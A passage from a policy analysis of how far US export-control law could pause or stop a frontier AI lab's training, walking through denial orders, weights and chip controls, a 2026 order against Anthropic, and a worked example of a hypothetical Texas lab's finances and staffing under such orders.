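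A denial order would therefore most plausibly stop a training run by leading a cloud company to switch off the chips the lab rents, and the pause would probably last days or weeks. A lab that owned its chips would be much safer from such a shutdown. A longer halt would require several partners to keep refusing lawful business, or investors to conclude that the government would never let the lab recover.

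### Why a company might obey a doubtful order

News Times and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* both report that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic contained a threat of criminal and civil penalties. The letter was not a denial order. Anthropic disagreed with it but obeyed it the same day.

Obeying can be sensible even if the order is probably unlawful. Let *q* be the probability that the courts would uphold the order, *L* the cost of obeying it, and *P* the cost of disobeying and then losing in court. A company that simply wants to minimize its expected losses should obey if:

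*q* > *L* ÷ *P*

If obeying costs $500 million and losing would cost $10 billion, the company should obey unless it is more than 95 percent sure of winning.

*P* is hard to estimate because BIS has considerable freedom in counting violations. It counted 429 in the Seagate case, or about one for every 17,000 drives. If it counted one violation for each of a lab's 100,000 foreign business customers, the maximum fine would be about $37 billion. BIS would be unlikely to collect that much from a company that disputed the law in good faith, but the company's directors could not be certain of leniency.

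Executives could also face up to 20 years in prison, a risk few would take to keep a product online for a few more weeks. The government can convict them only if the violation was willful, and a genuine belief that hosted access is not an export might be a defense. But after a letter from the Commerce Secretary, they could not claim to have been unaware of the government's position.

Disobedience would also make a temporary denial order much easier to justify. Before the June letter, Anthropic apparently needed no license for most foreign customers, so BIS would have struggled to identify an imminent violation. If Anthropic had announced after receiving the letter that it would keep serving those customers, BIS could have called this a deliberate violation that was certain to happen again. Anthropic would then have risked losing all its exports in order to keep selling two models abroad.

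Anthropic had more to lose than most companies because it was preparing to go public and its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion. Even a small chance of criminal charges could have delayed the share sale or reduced the price by more than the models would have earned in 18 days.

A company can avoid most of the risk of penalties by obeying an order while challenging it in court. But it loses sales while the case is pending, and the government can withdraw the order before a judge rules. A company that instead acts on its own reading of the rules risks penalties, as Seagate did. Seagate's chief executive said in 2023 that the company had believed its sales to Huawei were lawful, but it settled anyway.

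A lab would have less incentive to obey a government order to stop training. Anthropic gave up two products for a short time and could still sell its older models. A lab told to stop training indefinitely could permanently lose its position to competitors, so *L* would be much larger. The government's legal case would also be weaker, which would reduce *q*. The lab might pause for a few days to avoid penalties, but it would have strong reason to ask a court for emergency relief.

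### What BIS can do without evidence of a violation

If the government has no evidence that a lab has broken the rules, it can threaten penalties more easily than it can impose them. It must win a conviction to impose criminal penalties and offer a formal hearing to impose civil ones. In a civil case, a lab might also claim a right to a jury, citing *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that restricted the Securities and Exchange Commission's power to impose fines through its own judges. Courts might reject that argument because officials have traditionally had more freedom to regulate foreign commerce.

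A temporary denial order requires less proof, but BIS must still publish an account of the violation it expects. A prediction that a lab will train a dangerous model would not be enough, since training violates neither ECRA nor the EAR. BIS would need evidence of a violation such as secret transfers of weights to a restricted company. If BIS had only a suspicion, the administrative law judge could recommend within ten working days that the order be lifted, but the head of BIS would make the final decision.

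Past cases also suggest that finding evidence takes time. BIS received the first report about Quicksilver 28 months before it issued the temporary order. It fined Seagate about 19 months after the last illegal sale. It activated the denial order against ZTE only ten weeks after requesting information, because ZTE was already bound by a settlement.

BIS might look for old violations at a lab it wanted to stop. For example, the lab may have sent closed weights abroad in violation of 4E091 while that entry was in the regulations but officials were not enforcing it. BIS could investigate and demand records, but the lab would have a strong defense that it had relied on the government's promise not to enforce the entry. BIS would also struggle to show that the lab was about to break that rule again, because the rule no longer exists.

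A lab would be most exposed if it had already settled an export case and accepted a suspended denial order, as ZTE and Seagate did. BIS could then suspend the lab's export privileges for breaking the settlement, without proving that a new export violation was imminent. The government could also ask for a limit on training in the settlement, and a lab facing large fines might agree. Anthropic's published commitments of June 2026 do not include a suspended denial order. If the company broke them, Commerce could bring back the license requirement for its models but would still need grounds under section 766.24 to deny its export privileges.

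## What each power would stop if used against a US lab

The government has six main ways to use export law against a frontier lab. The table applies each one separately to the hypothetical lab in Texas, which owns its chips and serves customers at home and abroad. It assumes that BIS imposes the broadest version of each that its regulations could plausibly support. "Release" here means opening a hosted model to customers.

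| Power | Run already under way | Next run | Release | Overseas work | Speed | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights control | Continues | Slower if foreign staff lose access to the weights | No effect on a hosted model | Copies abroad need a license | Same day by letter, days by rule | Strong for copies sent abroad |
| Deemed-export licensing | Continues with US persons | Weeks or months late | No direct effect | Foreign offices need licenses for the same code | Same day by letter | Strong, with some First Amendment risk for code |
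| Access order | Continues | Little effect, and more chips may be free | Stops abroad, and perhaps for everyone | Foreign customers and staff lose the model | Hours | Untested and doubtful for hosted use |
| Chip controls | Continues | Cannot grow after about nine months to two years | No direct effect | New data centers need licenses | Days to issue, months to matter | Strong for chips going abroad, open to challenge if meant to keep chips out of Texas |
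| Limits on US persons' activities | Stops, if the order is lawful | Stops, if the order is lawful | Could stop too | Americans abroad must also stop | Same day by letter | Weak without a link to a listed weapon or foreign intelligence service |
| Denial order | Continues, unless a partner withdraws | Weeks or months late | Stops abroad only if hosted use is an export | Mostly stops | At once | Strong for exports, given evidence of an imminent violation, but does not cover training |

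Only the limits on US persons' activities would directly stop a training run, and BIS would struggle to justify using them against an ordinary commercial model. BIS can much more easily justify controls on weights and chips that go abroad, but those controls do not restrict the training itself.

### What the cases have in common

Companies often stopped more than the rules required. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers before it knew which factories the 2022 rule covered, and Anthropic withdrew two models from Americans who could lawfully have kept using them. Both companies found it quicker to stop everything than to work out what was still allowed.

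A lab would have less reason to overreact if the order affected its training, because it knows which of its engineers are foreign persons and where its chips are.

The government also tended to settle. It let ZTE resume business after a large payment, began licensing Nvidia's H20 chip a few months after restricting it, and withdrew the order against Anthropic after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed that withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). But his letter recorded Anthropic's commitments, and the government could ask another lab to pause training in return for lifting an order.

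ZTE depended on American parts for its Chinese factories, YMTC on American technicians, and Anthropic on customers, many of them foreign. A frontier lab that owns its American data centers already has in the country most of what it needs for its next training run, so export law may not stop it as quickly as these cases suggest.

### The strongest order against one lab

The strongest order would probably combine an is-informed letter with a temporary denial order. In the letter, BIS would:

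- require a license to send the weights of any of the lab's closed models abroad or release them to a foreign person, including copies saved during training
- declare that letting a foreign person use one of these models over a network is an export
- keep both requirements in force until further notice.

The denial order would use the standard terms, last 180 days and cover the lab's subsidiaries. Unlike the letter, it would also apply to the training code, the lab's foreign offices and anyone who supplies the lab abroad. Without evidence of an imminent violation, BIS could send only the letter.

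BIS could add a notice that the training run might support biological weapons. The notice would be the only part aimed at the run itself, but it would also be the part a court would be most likely to reject, so the example leaves it out.

Suppose the lab has 300 people working on its models, 60 of whom are foreign persons. It has $40 billion in cash, spends $5 billion a month and earns $4 billion, half of it abroad. It owns 400,000 chips in Texas, of which 200,000 serve customers, 100,000 are ten days into a 29-day training run, and 100,000 run experiments. It also has a smaller site in Abu Dhabi.

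On day 1, the lab cuts its 60 foreign engineers off from its code and weights. It stops sending software to its London office and shuts down the copies of its models in Abu Dhabi. Because it cannot check its customers' nationalities, it also closes its service to everyone. The training run continues with the other 240 staff. The 200,000 chips that had been serving customers are idle.

If a lab rented its chips, its cloud provider might panic and cut off access that day, stopping the training run. The lab could later resume from the last saved copy of the weights, so a week-long pause would delay it by little more than a week.

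By day 30, the lab has a stronger model than it had when the order arrived, because the run finished on day 20. BIS has probably ruled on the lab's appeal to the agency. A judge may also have heard the lab's request for emergency relief, which would focus on disputing the claim that hosted use is an export.

Meanwhile, the lab has built a system to check citizenship and immigration status, and its American customers return. They need only about half the chips that customers used before. The lab could use 200,000 chips for its next training run, twice as many as for the last one, and still have 100,000 for experiments. At 40 percent of the peak speed assumed earlier for an H100, those 200,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 29 days.

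**On day 180**, the denial order expires unless BIS renews it, but the letter stays in force. If the team began a six-month project on day 1, the 240 people have done 80 percent of the work and will finish about six weeks late. Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by a similar length of time, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

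The table shows what the lab has left, assuming that American customers pay nothing for the first month and their usual $2 billion a month after that, that chips fail at the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, and that every fault destroys a chip.

| | Before the order | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $40 billion | $40 billion | $35 billion | $20 billion |
| People with full access | 300 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
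| Customers | Worldwide | None | US persons | US persons |
| Working chips in Texas | 400,000 | 400,000 | About 397,000 | About 382,000 |
| Chips free for training and experiments | 200,000 | 400,000 | About 300,000 | About 280,000 |

Without the order, the lab would have had $34 billion on day 180. It would now be losing $3 billion a month, so the remaining $20 billion would last almost seven months. If $2 billion of its monthly spending was for new data centers and it postponed them, the money would last 20 months. The lab could then keep training models of about the same size, but it would have trouble building much larger ones.

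Staff might become a more serious problem than money. Rival American labs would not be under the order and could hire the 60 foreign engineers, who would have little to do in Texas. They could also recruit from the remaining 240. If 60 of those also left at the start, the six-month project would take ten months. Investors who expected the departures to continue might refuse to fund the lab. It could then fail, which would end its training, but probably only after a year or more.

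### The same order for every frontier lab

BIS could not easily issue a denial order against every frontier lab, because it would need evidence of an imminent violation at each one, so it would have to rely on letters or a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that once the government knows which technical features of a model concern it, BIS could put a control in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. A rule there could cover weights and training code above a threshold, with no exemption for employees, and could also declare hosted use an export.

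The first day would disrupt the public much more than Anthropic's withdrawal of two models did, when customers could switch to its older models or to a competitor. If every leading lab closed its service at once, businesses that had built their work around these models would have no comparable American substitute. The government would face intense pressure to relax the rule and might exempt trusted organizations within days, as it eventually did for Mythos 5.

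By day 30, runs under way at the start would have finished or still be going. The labs could restore service to Americans as they learned to check nationality. Unlike a denial order, a general rule would let them apply for licenses for their foreign staff, but BIS might receive hundreds of applications at once. A single lab would usually replace those staff by hiring US persons from its rivals. The labs could not all do this together, because the supply of experienced engineers with citizenship or green cards would be almost fixed in the short term.

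By day 180, labs that depend on selling access to their models would be short of money. Google and Meta could still pay for training out of their advertising income. Companies like these might buy weaker labs or hire their staff, leaving fewer organizations training frontier models. Computing power might also become cheaper for these companies, since the industry would no longer be using chips to serve foreign customers.

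A general order would also change the labs' incentives. A lab that is singled out keeps losing ground to its American competitors, so it has a strong reason to sue. If the order covers all of them, each can slow down without falling behind the others. Some might prefer that to racing, although they would still worry about developers in China.

BIS could make the slowdown last by combining the rule with controls on shipments of AI chip parts between foreign countries. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 chip rule contained a conditional 30-day exemption for shipments already on their way. A similar exemption would give labs one last delivery.

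The labs might try to move training abroad. To discourage this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could bring back the *AI Diffusion Rule*'s foreign direct product rule, which covered large closed models trained outside the United States. It could also put pressure on the host countries. In its November rule, BIS warned that it might impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerated evasion.

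A lab could also escape the rule by publishing its weights, unless BIS withdrew the exclusion for published material, as it did for encryption software.

### Models that only the lab can use

Both orders could leave the most capable models in use only inside the companies that made them. A lab that withdrew a new model from every customer would lose the sales but keep much of the research benefit, because its American employees could still use the model to build its successor. Outsiders would lose the chance to examine the model and defend themselves with it. Foreign testers would need licenses, so a lab that wanted independent checks might have to do without some of the people best able to perform them. A government worried about criminals using the model might accept this, but it would be a poor result for one worried that the lab will lose control of its own systems or that AI will rapidly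 improve itself.

An access order stops foreign customers from using a model but leaves American researchers free to use it to improve future frontier models. Stanton reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed almost the opposite restriction, a waiting period during which a lab could sell a much more capable new model but could not use it to improve future frontier models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

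### Whether export law is enough

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the practical effect of the June 2026 order "a global kill switch". That fairly describes what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the government got both models taken offline for everyone in an evening without going to court. Someone who thinks export law is already sufficient could add that the legal weaknesses hardly mattered, since Anthropic obeyed, the only known lawsuit ended without a ruling, and the government obtained commitments about future releases.

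But Rozenshtein was writing about access to models that Anthropic had already trained. He called the legal framework plausible but doubted that remote use is an export. He also concluded that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a defined process. The order showed that export law can control access to an existing model, but it did not test whether the same law can stop a lab from training a new one.

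Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined how much the government could do without new legislation in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo for the research organization Institute for Law & AI. They described a full oversight system as one that would track and license both the hardware for frontier models and the models' creation, and license their dissemination. They concluded that existing law could not provide such a system but might achieve some of its goals. They ranked the EAR among the most promising authorities and thought BIS was likely to find new uses for those regulations.

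That prediction came true within two years, when BIS controlled closed weights and the Commerce Department restricted access to a deployed model. Both measures concerned dissemination, and neither required a license to create a model. Bullock and colleagues wrote that BIS could in theory use the EAR to require licenses for activities related to creating AI, and that the First Amendment was the main legal obstacle. For a lab that keeps its code and weights secret, a more basic obstacle is that training involves no export.

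The memo also discusses laws that apply more directly inside the country. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defense, the government might allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet licensing requirements. It might also order other companies to prioritize different work over dangerous frontier models. Bullock and colleagues considered this unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive, and noted that no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Congress had last renewed the act only until September 2025, so using it now would depend on a later renewal. An emergency provision of the Communications Act of 1934 might allow the government to shut down servers, but they doubted any administration would use it that way.

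These alternatives weaken the claim that only a new statute could stop a training run, but they do not show that export law could stop one. An administration that used them would be relying on old, broad powers for a purpose Congress probably never considered.

Amodei wants Congress to grant the power expressly. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Rozenshtein, he said the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that presents unacceptable risks. By November he had extended this to training, in a proposal quoted by Stanton that would let the government block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases. The government would act through a well-defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions, and government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models first.

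This would give officials a lawful reason, which export law does not, to stop a run that has no foreign recipient and no known link to a weapon. They could also stop a dangerous run without the side effects of using export law, which would shut out a lab's foreign engineers and its customers in Toronto.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down enough to build it safely. He would keep export controls for their usual purpose, denying China chips and chipmaking equipment. He also has an interest in the outcome, since his company was the target of the June order and would benefit from a more predictable process and from rules that bind its competitors.

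In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further, but he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". Someone with that view might want a law that does more than block individual runs after testing.

Much of the disagreement is about what the government needs to stop. If the main danger is that foreign spies or criminals will use a model, an access order addresses it quickly, even if it greatly harms everyone else. If a model is already dangerous while the lab is training it or using it internally, export law restricts the wrong people. Controls on exports and foreign staff may prevent some theft of model weights, but an American insider can steal them too, and the surest protection is not to create them.

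Some of the dispute depends on facts that the labs know but outsiders cannot easily check, because the labs publish few of the relevant figures. A lab that relies on a few foreign engineers, rents all its chips and earns most of its money abroad might have to stop training soon after a combined order. A lab like the one in the example could continue for a year or more.

Nobody knows how long a lab would obey an order of doubtful legality. If a lab would obey an order to halt training indefinitely, as Anthropic obeyed its order for 18 days, the limits of ECRA would matter less in practice. But a lab told to stop training would have far more to lose than Anthropic did, so the June episode is weak evidence that it would comply for long.

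Congress may not settle the matter soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass and that a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate on AI safety. Just Security warns that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have to keep sending private, one-off directives like the letter to Anthropic.
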